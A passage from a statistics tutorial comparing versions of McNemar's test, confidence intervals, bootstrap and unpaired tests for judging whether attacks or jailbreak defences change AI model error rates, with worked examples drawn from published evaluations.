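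The continuity-corrected version subtracts 1 from the absolute difference between *b* and *c* before squaring, because counts are whole numbers and the normal curve is continuous. Williams gives only this formula, so a reader who follows that review will get the largest p-value of the four versions for these data.

The exact version of McNemar's test uses the binomial distribution instead of a normal approximation. Under the null hypothesis, the *n* discordant pairs behave like fair coin tosses, so the probability of exactly *k* tails is the number of ways to choose *k* tosses out of *n*, divided by 2ⁿ. For 32 tosses, 15,033,173 of the roughly 4.3 billion equally likely sequences have 8 tails or fewer, a probability of 0.0035. Doubling this to include the equally lopsided splits in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.0070.

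The mid-p version counts the observed split at half weight. Exactly 8 tails has a probability of 0.0024. Halving it on each of the two sides removes 0.0024 in all, which leaves 0.0046. (If *b* equals *c*, the exact p-value is 1, and the mid-p value is 1 minus half the probability of an even split.)

A split of 24 against 8 is hard to explain by chance under all four versions. With fewer pairs, their p-values can fall on opposite sides of 0.05. Fagerland and colleagues use a study in which doctors tested the airways of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children had over-reactive airways only afterwards and one only before, so *b* = 7 and *c* = 1. The chi-squared and mid-p versions give p-values of 0.034 and 0.039, while the exact and corrected versions give 0.070 and 0.077.

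Software often groups several versions of McNemar's test under one name. The manual for the statistics package NCSS, *Two Correlated Proportions (McNemar Test)*, describes the plain, corrected and exact forms together. If a paper reports only "McNemar's test", the reader has to work out which version produced the p-value.

Williams prefers a Bayesian version, which starts from a prior belief about the share of discordant pairs in *b* and updates it with the data. If every share from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, then after observing *b* = 24 and *c* = 8, the probability that the true share is below one half is 0.0023. This is exactly half the mid-p value, as it is for any counts with *b* greater than *c*. But the Bayesian result is a probability about the attack itself and depends on the prior, so an evaluator who already doubts that the attack works would get a different answer.

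### Why the exact version is conservative

The exact version guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 5%, but the actual rate is often much lower because whole counts allow only certain p-values. With 32 discordant pairs, a split of 23 to 9 has an exact p-value of 0.020, and the next most lopsided split, 22 to 10, has 0.0501. A split of 22 to 10 is therefore not significant at the 5% level, and the test's true false-positive rate is 2.0%. The mid-p version gives 22 to 10 a p-value of 0.035, which makes it significant and raises the true rate to 5.01%.

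Fagerland and colleagues measured how much this matters. They worked out false-positive rates in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, by adding up the probabilities of all possible tables instead of simulating them:

| Version | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate | Pairs for 80% power, 25-point change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 4.3% | 5.4% | 42 |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | 43 |
| Exact binomial | 2.0% | 3.7% | 49 |
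| Continuity-corrected | 1.9% | 3.6% | 50 |

The numbers of pairs are averages over 15 combinations of rates and dependence, and Fagerland and colleagues warn against using them to plan a study. On average, a conservative version needs about 15% more images for the same chance of detecting the attack. The average error rates are somewhat lower than in a typical study, because many of the scenarios have rates close to 0% or 100%.

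The chi-squared version's false positive rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though never by more than 0.4 percentage points. The mid-p version's rate never exceeded 5%, although no theorem guarantees this. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version in all situations, accept the chi-squared version where small excesses do not matter, and advise against the exact and corrected versions.

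They also tested an exact unconditional version, which considers every possible table with *N* pairs instead of fixing the number of discordant pairs. It takes the largest p-value over all possible values of the true flip rate, so it keeps the 5% guarantee. It performed about as well as mid-p but is much harder to compute. In 2013, only one commercial package offered it.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, simulated larger evaluations of 500 questions each, with accuracies from 50% to 90% and varying agreement between the two runs. All versions had false-positive rates within 1.1 percentage points of 5%. Kotawala then set the true difference to give a theoretical power of 80%. Median power was 79% for the chi-squared and mid-p versions and 76% for the exact and corrected versions.

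The median loss of 3 points is much smaller than Fagerland and colleagues' results might lead one to expect, probably because 500 questions produce more discordant pairs, which narrows the gaps between possible p-values. In the least favourable setting, however, the exact and corrected versions fell more than 10 points short of 80%, and the chi-squared and mid-p versions fell 5 to 6 points short. The conservative versions perform worst when there are few discordant pairs, which can happen even in an evaluation with many images if the model is accurate and the attack is weak.

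### One-sided tests

A two-sided p-value counts lopsided splits in both directions, while a one-sided p-value counts only those in which the attack raises the rate. For a split of 24 against 8, the one-sided exact p-value is 0.0035, half the two-sided one.

Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided exact test because they only want to know whether compression makes a model worse. This is legitimate if the evaluator picks the direction before seeing the data and would treat a change in the other direction the same as no change. An evaluator who instead picks the direction the data favour is effectively running two tests at 5% each, with a false-positive rate of up to 10%.

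The second condition is often hard to meet with attacks. Some models in the MLCommons benchmark gave fewer unsafe responses under attack, which an evaluator would want to know. If the counts in the invented evaluation were reversed, with *b* = 8 and *c* = 24, the one-sided p-value would be 0.999. The evaluator could report only that there was no evidence of harm, not that the attack had reduced errors.

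Confident predictions about direction can also be wrong. Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari (2026), in *SteeringFrames*, compared their attack with the strongest earlier one on the same 100 harmful requests. On Gemma-3-12B, theirs alone succeeded on 26 requests and the earlier attack alone on 6. The split was 31 to 3 on Ministral-3-14B, but 3 to 31 in favor of the earlier attack on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their two-sided exact tests gave p-values below 0.001 for all three models. A one-sided test for superiority would not have detected the difference on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

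A one-sided test makes most sense for a targeted attack, where the outcome is an unusual phrase that the model would almost never write on its own. Even then, the coin model can be wrong. Liu and Lao found the attacker's phrase, or something close to it, in only two pairs. With two pairs in one direction and none in the other, the one-sided exact p-value is 0.25. But if clean images practically never produce the phrase, the two cases are good evidence that the attack caused them. McNemar's test does not take into account how rarely the phrase occurs without an attack, because it only compares *b* with *c*.

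### Significant by one version and not by another

In Kotawala's main example, the choice of version determines whether the difference between two models is significant at the 0.05 level. On HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text, Gemma-7B answered 82.5% of 10,042 questions correctly and Llama-3-8B 82.0%. Gemma alone was right on 295 questions and Llama alone on 249. The chi-squared version gives p = 0.049 and the exact version p = 0.054.

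The two p-values represent practically the same evidence and look like opposite findings only if 0.05 is treated as a strict cutoff. The mid-p version also gives 0.049, but the 95% interval from a paired bootstrap, a resampling method described below, contains zero. The versions of the test fall on different sides of 0.05 even with 544 discordant pairs, more than most attack evaluations will have, because the result happens to be borderline. On the six other close comparisons that Kotawala examined, no method showed a significant difference.

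An evaluator has to choose the version before seeing the p-values, because otherwise they can report whichever one suits the paper. Choosing among two-sided versions does limited damage. For a given number of discordant pairs, they all rank the splits in the same order, from even to lopsided, so picking the smallest p-value amounts to using the most lenient version throughout. Switching between one-sided and two-sided tests is worse, since it can halve the p-value. A written plan should name the version, the number of sides and the significance level.

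### Which version to use

For most attack evaluations, the two-sided mid-p version is the best default. It is nearly as powerful as the chi-squared version, and its false-positive rate stayed below 5% in every scenario that Fagerland and colleagues tried. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate medical AI, describes it as often preferred in small and moderate samples.

With hundreds of discordant pairs, the chi-squared version gives practically the same answer as the exact and mid-p versions, and anyone can compute it on a pocket calculator. With very few, its p-value can be too small. If there are four discordant pairs and all favour the attacker, the chi-squared p-value is 0.046, but the exact p-value is 0.125, the probability that four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way. The mid-p version needs at least five discordant pairs to reach significance at the 5% level, and the exact version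 needs six.

Some evaluators choose the version of McNemar's test based on the number of discordant pairs. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which compares text classifiers, uses mid-p for fewer than 20 discordant pairs and chi-squared for 20 or more. Such a rule is sound if the evaluator states it beforehand, because no one can tell from the total *b* + *c* which side is ahead. But switching tests has little benefit, since mid-p works for any number of discordant pairs.

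The exact version is still useful when a guarantee matters more than power, for example when a vendor is likely to contest a claim that its model is vulnerable. Fagerland and colleagues would use the unconditional version even then, and it is the better choice if software for it is available. When the result is as clear as Bissenali and colleagues' 26 to 6, the exact version's lower power doesn't matter. The continuity-corrected version is hard to justify because it approximates the exact one, which a computer can calculate directly.

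### An interval for the net change

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the net change in error rate, whereas a p-value of 0.0046 does not show whether the attack raises that rate by 1 point or by 15. Intervals computed this way should contain the true net change in 95% of repeated evaluations.

The simplest is the Wald interval, which takes the observed net change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For paired data, the standard error is

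√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*)/*N*

In the invented evaluation, the standard error of the difference is √(32 − 1.28)/200 = 0.0277, or 2.77 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 8 ± 5.4 points, or 2.6 to 13.4 points.

The Wald interval is unreliable in small samples. If an evaluator tests ten images and no answer changes, *b* and *c* are both zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0, even though ten images are too few to show that the attack has no effect. Bonett and Price proposed a simple correction, which is to add 1 to both *b* and *c*, and 2 to *N*, before using the same formula.

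Newcombe's interval takes more steps but copes better with small numbers and with rates near zero. NCSS gives the formulas for the version that follows. The evaluator first calculates a Wilson interval, a standard interval for a single rate, for each condition. It runs from 13.3% to 23.9% for the attacked rate of 18% and from 6.6% to 14.9% for the clean rate of 10%. The next step estimates how strongly the two runs agree:

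φ = (*ad* − *bc* − *N*/2)/√((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

Here φ = 1,580/4,610 = 0.34. (The *N*/2 is a correction that applies only when *ad* is greater than *bc*, and it may not push φ below zero.) For the lower limit, the attacked rate could be 4.7 points lower and the clean rate 4.9 points higher. Both would rarely happen together, so the formula combines the two distances:

lower limit = 8 − √(4.7² − 2 × 0.34 × 4.7 × 4.9 + 4.9²) = 2.5 points

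The upper limit uses the distances in the opposite directions, 5.9 and 3.4 points, and comes to 13.7 points.

Tango's interval contains every net change that a McNemar-style test would not reject. It includes a candidate value if the observed difference *b* − *c* is within 1.96 standard deviations of the difference expected under that value, with the standard deviation also calculated as if that value were true. For a candidate of zero, this calculation is the chi-squared version of McNemar's test, so the interval excludes zero exactly when that version is significant. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* notes the same agreement between Tango's interval and the related test by Nam, which can also test for net changes other than zero.

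| 95% interval, in percentage points | Invented evaluation (change of 8) | 21 children (change of 28.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 2.6 to 13.4 | 5.2 to 52.0 |
| Bonett–Price | 2.4 to 13.5 | 1.3 to 50.8 |
| Newcombe | 2.5 to 13.7 | 2.6 to 50.7 |
| Tango | 2.6 to 13.8 | 2.6 to 51.7 |

The figures for the children come from *Paired contrasts*, a guide to the ratesci statistics package, which calculates ten such intervals side by side. The choice of interval hardly matters with 200 images, but with 21 children the Wald interval starts at 5.2 points, twice as far from zero as Newcombe's or Tango's, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

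Researchers disagree about which of the better intervals is best. According to *A Unified Approach for Constructing Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests Using h-function* (2021), Tango recommended his own interval for large differences and two of Newcombe's for small ones. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* describes simulations by Wenzel and Zapf in which Tango's interval was among the best at every sample size. The ratesci guide recommends a newer version of Tango's interval that corrects for skewness. Tango's interval is a sensible choice to report with a chi-squared or mid-p test, and Newcombe's is a sensible choice for someone working in a spreadsheet. When a result is close to the significance threshold, the interval and the p-value can lead to different conclusions unless both come from the same method, so the analysis plan should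 specify the interval as well as the test.

### Graded scores

Some scorers give a grade instead of a yes or no. StrongREJECT, for instance, rates from 0 to 1 how useful an answer to a harmful request is. Turning grades into yes or no with a cut-off discards information, and the result can depend on the cut-off. The alternative is to subtract the clean score from the attacked score in each pair and test whether the average difference is zero.

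The sign-flip permutation test extends the coin idea to such differences. If the attack does nothing, the two scores in a pair could just as well have come in the opposite order, so each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. Suppose six images have differences of +0.6, +0.5, +0.4, +0.3, +0.2 and −0.1, which add up to 1.9. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign the six signs. Two of them, the observed one and the one with all signs positive, give a total of 1.9 or more. Reversing every sign in those two gives totals of −1.9 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 4/64, or about 0.06.

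For 200 images there are too many sign patterns to list, so a computer tries perhaps 10,000 random ones and counts how many give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one. The p-value is that count plus 1, divided by the number of patterns tried plus 1, so it can never be zero. With yes-or-no outcomes, every difference is +1, −1 or 0, and flipping the sign of a zero changes nothing. As Kotawala points out, the sign-flip test is then the same as the exact binomial version of McNemar's test.

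The paired bootstrap estimates how much the average difference would vary from sample to sample. The computer draws 200 pairs at random from the 200 in the data, putting each one back after drawing it, so some pairs appear several times and others not at all. It keeps the two scores of each pair together. It records the average difference, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages. If zero lies outside this range, the difference is significant at the 5% level. For the yes-or-no data of the invented evaluation, the range is about 2.5 to 13.5 points, close to the other intervals.

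In Kotawala's simulations with yes-or-no data, the bootstrap did as well as the chi-squared version, with a median power of 79%. Kotawala recommends the bootstrap for graded scores. Bissenali and colleagues use a bootstrap interval for the size of the difference and a sign-flip test for the p-value. On Gemma-3-12B, their attack scored 0.12 higher on StrongREJECT than the earlier attack, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.16 and a p-value below 0.001.

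Williams calls the paired t-test the standard choice for real-valued scores. The test divides the average difference by its standard error and compares the result with a bell-shaped curve. With hundreds of pairs, it usually agrees with the other two methods.

Small samples of graded scores need more care because the sign-flip test assumes that each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. An attack might improve most answers slightly and ruin a few completely, which leaves the average unchanged but makes the differences lopsided. With only a dozen images, the p-value can then be misleading. The bootstrap does not assume symmetry, but a dozen images may include none of the ruined answers, in which case the resamples will not include any either.

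## Why the unpaired test is usually conservative, and when it is not

An evaluator who has the two rates but not the four counts cannot run McNemar's test. The usual substitute is a two-proportion test, which treats the clean and attacked rates as if they came from separate sets of images. In the invented evaluation, it gives a p-value of 0.021, while the chi-squared version of McNemar's test gives 0.0047. Both p-values are for the same 8-point change, but the tests use different estimates of how much that change could vary by chance.

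### The two-proportion test

The null hypothesis is again that the target outcome is equally common on clean and attacked images. The test estimates the shared rate by pooling all the runs. There were 20 target outcomes in 200 clean runs and 36 in 200 attacked runs, so the pooled rate *p̄* is 56/400, or 14%. If the two sets of runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*N*) = √(2 × 0.14 × 0.86/200) = 3.47 percentage points

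The observed difference of 8 points is 8/3.47 = 2.31 standard errors from zero, which gives the p-value of 0.021. McNemar's test divides the same difference by a standard error of only 2.8 points.

The two-proportion test uses all 400 runs but gives weaker evidence than the test that uses only 32 pairs, because it does not correctly account for how the two rates vary together.

### The missing covariance

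The variance of an estimate is the square of its standard error. For the difference between two rates,

Var(difference) = Var(clean) + Var(attacked) − 2Cov(clean, attacked)

The covariance is positive if the target outcome tends to occur on the same images in both runs. It is zero if the runs use separate sets of images, and the two-proportion test leaves the covariance out.

For a single pair, the covariance is the share of pairs with the target outcome in both runs, minus the share expected if the runs were unrelated. In the invented evaluation, this is 12/200 − 0.10 × 0.18 = 0.042. The variances are 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.090 in the clean run and 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.148 in the attacked run. If we ignore the covariance, the variance of the difference is their sum, 0.238, and the standard error for 200 pairs is √(0.238/200), or 3.4 percentage points. Subtracting twice the covariance lowers the variance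 to 0.154 and the standard error to 2.8 points.

The covariance is positive here because some images are hard with or without an attack. Of the 20 images the model got wrong without the attack, it got 12 (60%) wrong with it. Of the other 180, it got only 24 (13%) wrong with the attack. If a sample happens to contain many hard images, both error rates go up and the difference between them changes much less. The two-proportion test still includes this shared variation in its estimate of the uncertainty about the attack's effect.

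The correlation ρ puts the covariance on a scale from −1 to 1. Here it is 0.042/√(0.090 × 0.148) = 0.36. When the two underlying rates are equal, the true variance of the difference is 1 − ρ times the variance that the two-proportion test assumes. The test asks for a difference of 1.96 of its own standard errors, which amounts to 1.96/√(1 − ρ) true ones. In large samples, its true false-positive rate at a nominal 5% is therefore:

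| Correlation between the runs | True standard errors needed | True false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 | 5% |
| 0.36 (invented evaluation) | 2.46 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.77 | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 4.38 | 0.001% |

When the two-proportion test is conservative, it produces fewer false positives but also misses more real effects. If the true rates and correlation were those of the invented evaluation, it would detect the effect in about 67% of evaluations with 200 images, compared with about 81% for the chi-squared version of McNemar's test.

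Checking whether two error bars overlap is more conservative still. In the invented evaluation, the 95% Wilson interval for the clean rate ends at 14.9% and the one for the attacked rate starts at 13.3%. The intervals overlap, although the difference is significant in both tests. Even for independent samples, when the true rates are equal, two equally wide 95% intervals fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time.

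### The cost in real evaluations

Kübler and colleagues estimate how much the unpaired test overstates the variance when comparing a language model before and after compression. They take an accuracy of about 50% and a flip rate of about 10% as typical. Under the null hypothesis, the variance of the difference is then 0.10/*N*, but adding the two separate variances gives 0.50/*N*, which is five times too large. The standard error is therefore too large by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.8, the last row of the table above.

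Kübler and colleagues measured a 0.79-point drop in the accuracy of Llama-3.1 8B. The paired test gave a one-sided p-value of 0.00002, while treating the two accuracies as independent obscured the drop. A standard error 2.2 times too large would alone raise a p-value of 0.00002 to about 0.03. Kübler and colleagues point out that the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used evaluation program, reports a standard error for each model's score separately, which makes it easy to treat the scores as independent by mistake.

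Kotawala instead compared the number of questions each test needs, using 40 comparisons between language models on a public leaderboard. To detect the same difference with the same power, a formula for independent samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired test. The ratio ranged from 1.33 to 5.39, and half of the comparisons fell between 1.60 and 2.75. It closely followed the theoretical value of 1/(1 − ρ), so the median corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.53.

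Those comparisons are between different models, whereas an attack evaluation runs the same model twice. A weak attack leaves most answers unchanged, so the correlation could easily be higher than between two models. A strong attack that changes most answers would lower the correlation, but its effect is usually obvious under either test.

Pairing can determine whether a difference is significant even with a thousand items. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) had language models sort scanned documents into categories and varied the wording of the prompt. On one set of 1,001 documents, gpt-oss-20b was 84.3% accurate with a prompt that only named the categories and 82.3% accurate with one that added dictionary definitions. It classified 34 documents correctly only with the first prompt and 14 only with the second. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.006, or 0.044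 after their correction for the number of tests. An unpaired two-proportion test on the same accuracies would give 0.23.

### When the unpaired statistic is larger

The two tests are easier to compare when both are written in terms of counts:

- McNemar's *z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*)
- two-proportion *z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*N* × 2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*))

The two statistics have the same numerator but different quantities under the square root in the denominator. McNemar's test uses the observed number of discordant pairs, while the unpaired test uses the number expected if the two runs were unrelated and both had the pooled rate *p̄*. Under those assumptions, the probability that exactly one run of a pair shows the target outcome is 2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*). In the invented evaluation, the expected number is 200 × 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 48.2, and the observed number is 32.

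McNemar's statistic is therefore larger whenever fewer answers flip than unrelated runs would produce. The pooled rate is (2*a* + *b* + *c*)/(2*N*), so the condition is

*b* + *c* < (2*a* + *b* + *c*)(2*d* + *b* + *c*)/(2*N*)

Multiplying both sides by 2*N*, which equals 2(*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*), and cancelling the terms they share leaves

(*b* + *c*)² < 4*ad*

In the invented evaluation, (*b* + *c*)² is 1,024 and 4*ad* is 7,488, so the condition holds. It also holds in the table with the same rates but only 16 discordant pairs, and fails in the one with 56, where *a* is zero. The two-proportion test gives p = 0.021 for all three tables because it uses only the rates. McNemar's test gives 0.00006 for 16 discordant pairs, 0.0047 for 32 and 0.03 for 56, so the unpaired test overstates the evidence in the table with 56.

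With these rates, McNemar's statistic is larger if at least 4 images show the target outcome in both runs. If the runs were unrelated, an average of 3.6 images would do so, so the threshold is close to zero correlation. It is slightly above zero because the correlation is positive when *ad* exceeds *bc*, but McNemar's statistic is larger only when 4*ad* exceeds (*b* + *c*)², which is more than 4*bc* unless *b* and *c* are equal. When *b* and *c* are very different, the unpaired test can therefore give the larger statistic even with a small positive correlation.

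### When the target outcome never occurs on clean images

In targeted attacks, often no clean image shows the target outcome. Then *a* is zero, so 4*ad* is zero, and the two-proportion statistic is always larger than the paired statistic.

Suppose a model outputs the attack's target phrase on 5 of 100 attacked images and on none of the clean versions. The two-proportion test gives p = 0.024 and the exact version of McNemar's test gives p = 0.0625, so only the two-proportion test is significant at the 0.05 level.

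The missing pairing explains almost none of the difference between the two-proportion test and the exact McNemar test. Unrelated runs with the same pooled rate would produce 4.9 discordant pairs on average, and there were 5. The chi-squared version of McNemar's test uses the pairing and still gives p = 0.025, practically the same as the two-proportion test. The difference arises because both of these tests use a normal curve to approximate the distribution of five events, and the exact test does not.

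Fisher's exact test, which is the exact counterpart of the two-proportion test, confirms this. It also treats the runs as unpaired, but it counts the possible arrangements instead of using a curve. Five of the 200 runs showed the phrase. If the attack made no difference, those could have been any five of the 200, and the probability that all five would be attacked runs is

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96)/(200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) = 0.030

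Doubling this to count the equally extreme result in the other direction gives p = 0.059, close to the 0.0625 from the exact paired test. In the invented evaluation, which has more events, Fisher's test gives about 0.03 and the two-proportion test gives 0.021.

The paired bootstrap respects the pairing but has a similar weakness with so few events. A resample of 100 pairs misses all five discordant ones with a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. In every other resample the attacked rate is higher, so the two-sided p-value is only about 0.012. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle e-mail, warns that when there are only a handful of discordant pairs and all point the same way, a bootstrap over all items treats them as a stable average and is anti-conservative. The study uses McNemar's exact test instead for its yes-or-no outcomes. In 20 of its 114 comparisons, there were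 fewer than 10 discordant pairs.

Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, analysed one set of results both ways. They were testing whether an AI model could replace people in rating the sound quality of customer-service calls. They damaged recordings in six ways, such as by adding noise, and for each of eight aspects of quality checked whether the model's score and the average human score fell by at least one point. This gave 48 comparisons between the model and the human average, each using seven or eight recordings.

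The first analysis used Newcombe's interval for two independent rates, which has no term for agreement between the runs, and seven comparisons were significant. Because both judges had rated the same recordings, Sayyad and colleagues repeated the analysis with McNemar's exact test, and only two comparisons remained significant. In those two, the human score dropped on all eight recordings and the model's score dropped on none.

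In all seven flagged comparisons, one judge never lowered its score, so *a* was zero:

| Split of discordant pairs | Comparisons | Exact McNemar | Mid-p McNemar | Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 0 | 2 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.0002 |
| 5 to 0 | 3 | 0.0625 | 0.031 | 0.021 to 0.026 |
| 4 to 0 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.077 |

Sayyad and colleagues attribute the difference to the stricter paired test, but the p-values in the table suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Fisher's test ignores the pairing and still finds no significant difference in the two comparisons with a 4 to 0 split, so their apparent significance came from the approximate interval. The three comparisons with a 5 to 0 split are significant under Fisher's test and the mid-p version of the paired test, and lose significance only because the exact version is so conservative. With eight recordings, the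 choice between an exact and an approximate method matters at least as much as the choice between a paired and an unpaired one.

### Negative correlation

The unpaired test can also give too many false positives in large samples if results from the clean and attacked runs are negatively correlated, meaning that images that show the target outcome when clean are less likely than the others to show it when attacked.

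An attack that reverses answers would have this effect. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions about 200 images, and the target outcome is "yes". The model says "yes" to 90 of the clean images, and the attack reverses every answer, so it says "yes" to 110 of the attacked images. Then *b* = 110, *c* = 90 and no pairs are unchanged. The share of "yes" answers rises by 10 percentage points. The two-proportion test gives *z* = 2.0 and p = 0.046, but McNemar's test gives *z* = 1.41 and p = 0.16.

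The attack clearly has an effect, since it changed all 200 answers, but both tests assess only whether it makes "yes" more common. A split of 110 to 90 is weak evidence that it does. The unpaired test overstates this evidence because it is calculated as if there were 100 discordant pairs, when there are 200.

Less extreme cases could arise with untargeted attacks that push a model away from its clean answer, whether or not that answer was right. If a question has only two options, a model pushed away from the wrong answer gives the right one. The attack then tends to correct errors the model made on clean images while causing new errors on questions it had answered correctly.

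The two rates limit how negative the correlation can be. The formula that Kotawala gives implies that the lowest possible correlation is −*p*/(1 − *p*) when both rates equal *p* and *p* is at most one half. With rates of 10%, that is −0.11, and the two-proportion test's false-positive rate rises only to 6.3%. With rates of 50%, the correlation can fall to −1, which raises the false-positive rate to 16.6%. Negative correlation is therefore a minor concern when the target outcome is rare in both runs, but it matters more when the outcome occurs about half the time, as a particular answer to a yes-or-no question often does.

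### Invalid or only weak

Larson and Leach write that an unpaired test on their paired documents would be "both invalid and less powerful". Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026) make a milder claim in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, which compares ways of choosing among cropped copies of an image for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They say an unpaired test would "overstate the variance and understate significance" because they tested every method on the same images.

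The disagreement is partly about the word "invalid". The two-proportion test assumes independent samples, and two runs on the same images are not independent, so the assumption is false whatever the correlation. But a test is commonly called valid if its false-positive rate does not exceed the stated level. By that standard, the two-proportion test is valid in large samples when the correlation is positive, though it has low power. It is invalid when the correlation is negative, and sometimes when there are very few events.

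The strongest warning against the unpaired test comes from Dietterich (1998), who compared five tests experimentally in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*. He found that a test for the difference of two proportions has a high false-positive rate in certain situations and concluded that it should never be used. Later guides have repeated this advice, including *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018), which cites Dietterich as its reason for preferring McNemar's test.

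Dietterich's result does not carry over directly to attacks. He asked whether one learning algorithm outperforms another, and chance variation in the training data can make such a difference look more certain than it is. An attack evaluation usually concerns one model that is already trained. The advice never to use the unpaired test is still good when choosing a test, because ignoring the pairing gains nothing if the four counts are available. But it is a poor reason to dismiss a published result. When only the rates are available, the unpaired test can still be informative, particularly if it finds a significant effect despite its low power.

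Unpaired tests are the right choice when the two rates come from different images. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), which tested open models on the Spanish exam for medical residencies, uses both paired and unpaired tests. Two vision models answered 171 questions with the correct image, with no image and with the image from another question. The study compares these conditions with McNemar's exact test, which is paired, because the questions are the same. It uses Fisher's exact test, which is unpaired, for rates calculated only over the questions each model answered correctly, because those questions differ between models.

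The same situation arises with attacks when an evaluator compares two models on *b*/(*b* + *d*), the success rate that excludes images already showing the target outcome when clean. Each model has its own denominator, but the two sets of images overlap because both models will get the easy images right. Fisher's test is therefore only an approximation here, and the shared images could make it conservative for the same reason as before.

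### What a published unpaired result reveals

A reader who finds only an unpaired test in a paper can often work out what the paired test might have shown. The first step is to find the possible range of discordant pairs. From the limits on the overlap that Wei and colleagues give, it follows that

- the fewest possible discordant pairs equal the difference between the two counts
- the most possible equal the sum of the two counts or, if it is smaller, 2*N* minus that sum

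McNemar's test can then be run at both ends of the range. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, provide suitable figures. They tested defences against jailbreak prompts and say openly that their two-proportion tests are unpaired. Each comparison below is based on their corpus of 100 prompts, run with and without a defence, and the undefended run takes the place of the clean run. The first and third rows concern the model Granite 4.1 and the second concerns Phi-4:

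| Successful jailbreaks, without and with the defence | Unpaired p-value | Possible discordant pairs | McNemar p-value with the fewest | McNemar p-value with the most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 and 49 | 0.32 | 7 to 95 | 0.008 | 0.47 |
| 24 and 38 | 0.03 | 14 to 62 | 0.0002 | 0.08 |
| 56 and 28 | 0.00006 | 28 to 84 | 0.0000001 | 0.002 |

(These are p-values from the chi-squared version. With 7 discordant pairs, the exact version gives 0.016.)

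Pratap and colleagues report that the fall from 56 to 49 was not significant. That is correct for their test, but a paired test on the same counts could give a result anywhere from clearly significant to far from significant, so the published counts do not establish whether the defence helped. The paired result would be significant if at most 11 prompts changed outcome, which requires a correlation of about 0.79 or more. This is plausible, since Kübler and colleagues' typical figures imply a correlation of 0.8.

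For the fall from 56 to 28, by contrast, even the least favourable arrangement gives p = 0.002, so the conclusion does not depend on the pairing. This assumes that all 100 prompts produced an answer in both runs, but across the six models, 43 of the 600 runs with this defence ended in errors.

The rise from 24 to 38, where the defence seems to have made the model less safe, is an intermediate case. It would be significant under McNemar's test with up to 50 discordant pairs, and independent runs would produce about 43. The rise could lose significance only if the runs were negatively correlated. There is no obvious reason to expect that, since a prompt that gets past a model's safety training once is likely to do so again.

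The range is not needed if the paper also reports how many outcomes flipped in either direction. The chi-squared statistics are the squares of the two *z* values, so

McNemar's statistic = two-proportion statistic × *N* × 2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/(*b* + *c*)

In the invented evaluation, this is 5.32 × 48.2/32 = 8.0, the same as from the full table. Readers can therefore run a paired test if a paper reports the two rates, the number of images and the flip rate. The label-change rate cannot replace the flip rate here because it also counts wrong answers that change to different wrong answers. Including these would inflate *b* + *c* and make the attack's effect look less certain than it is.

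## Repeated runs and several questions per image

In the invented evaluation, 32 of 200 outcomes changed between the clean run and the attacked run. Some of them might also have changed if the evaluator had simply run the clean images again. Kübler and colleagues measured how often this happens with a text model, Llama-3.1 8B. They ran 25,282 benchmark questions, then repeated the evaluation under four conditions that should have made no difference:

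| Change from the original run | Flip rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (the same command again) | 1.3% | +0.02 points |
| Different software for running the model | 2.8% | +0.08 points |
| One graphics processor instead of eight | 2.4% | +0.01 points |
| An older type of graphics processor | 2.7% | +0.14 points |

The benchmark ran the model at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next word, but its answers can still vary between runs. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can vary with the hardware, the software and the other requests being processed. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that word.

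Answers vary much more when the model picks words at random in proportion to their probability. In one experiment, Kübler and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.3 so that about 20% of scores would flip from run to run. Even then, 5,604 of the 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions had the same score in all ten runs. The model was less certain on the others.

Hosted VLMs' answers also vary between identical calls at temperature zero. In *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection*, Ramachandra and Li (2026) showed GPT-4o a trusted photo of a person and a document photo, and asked whether the document photo was a morph, a blend of two people's faces. They made three identical calls for each of 160 photo pairs. Depending on the prompt, the three answers conflicted on 1.9% to 6.9% of the pairs.

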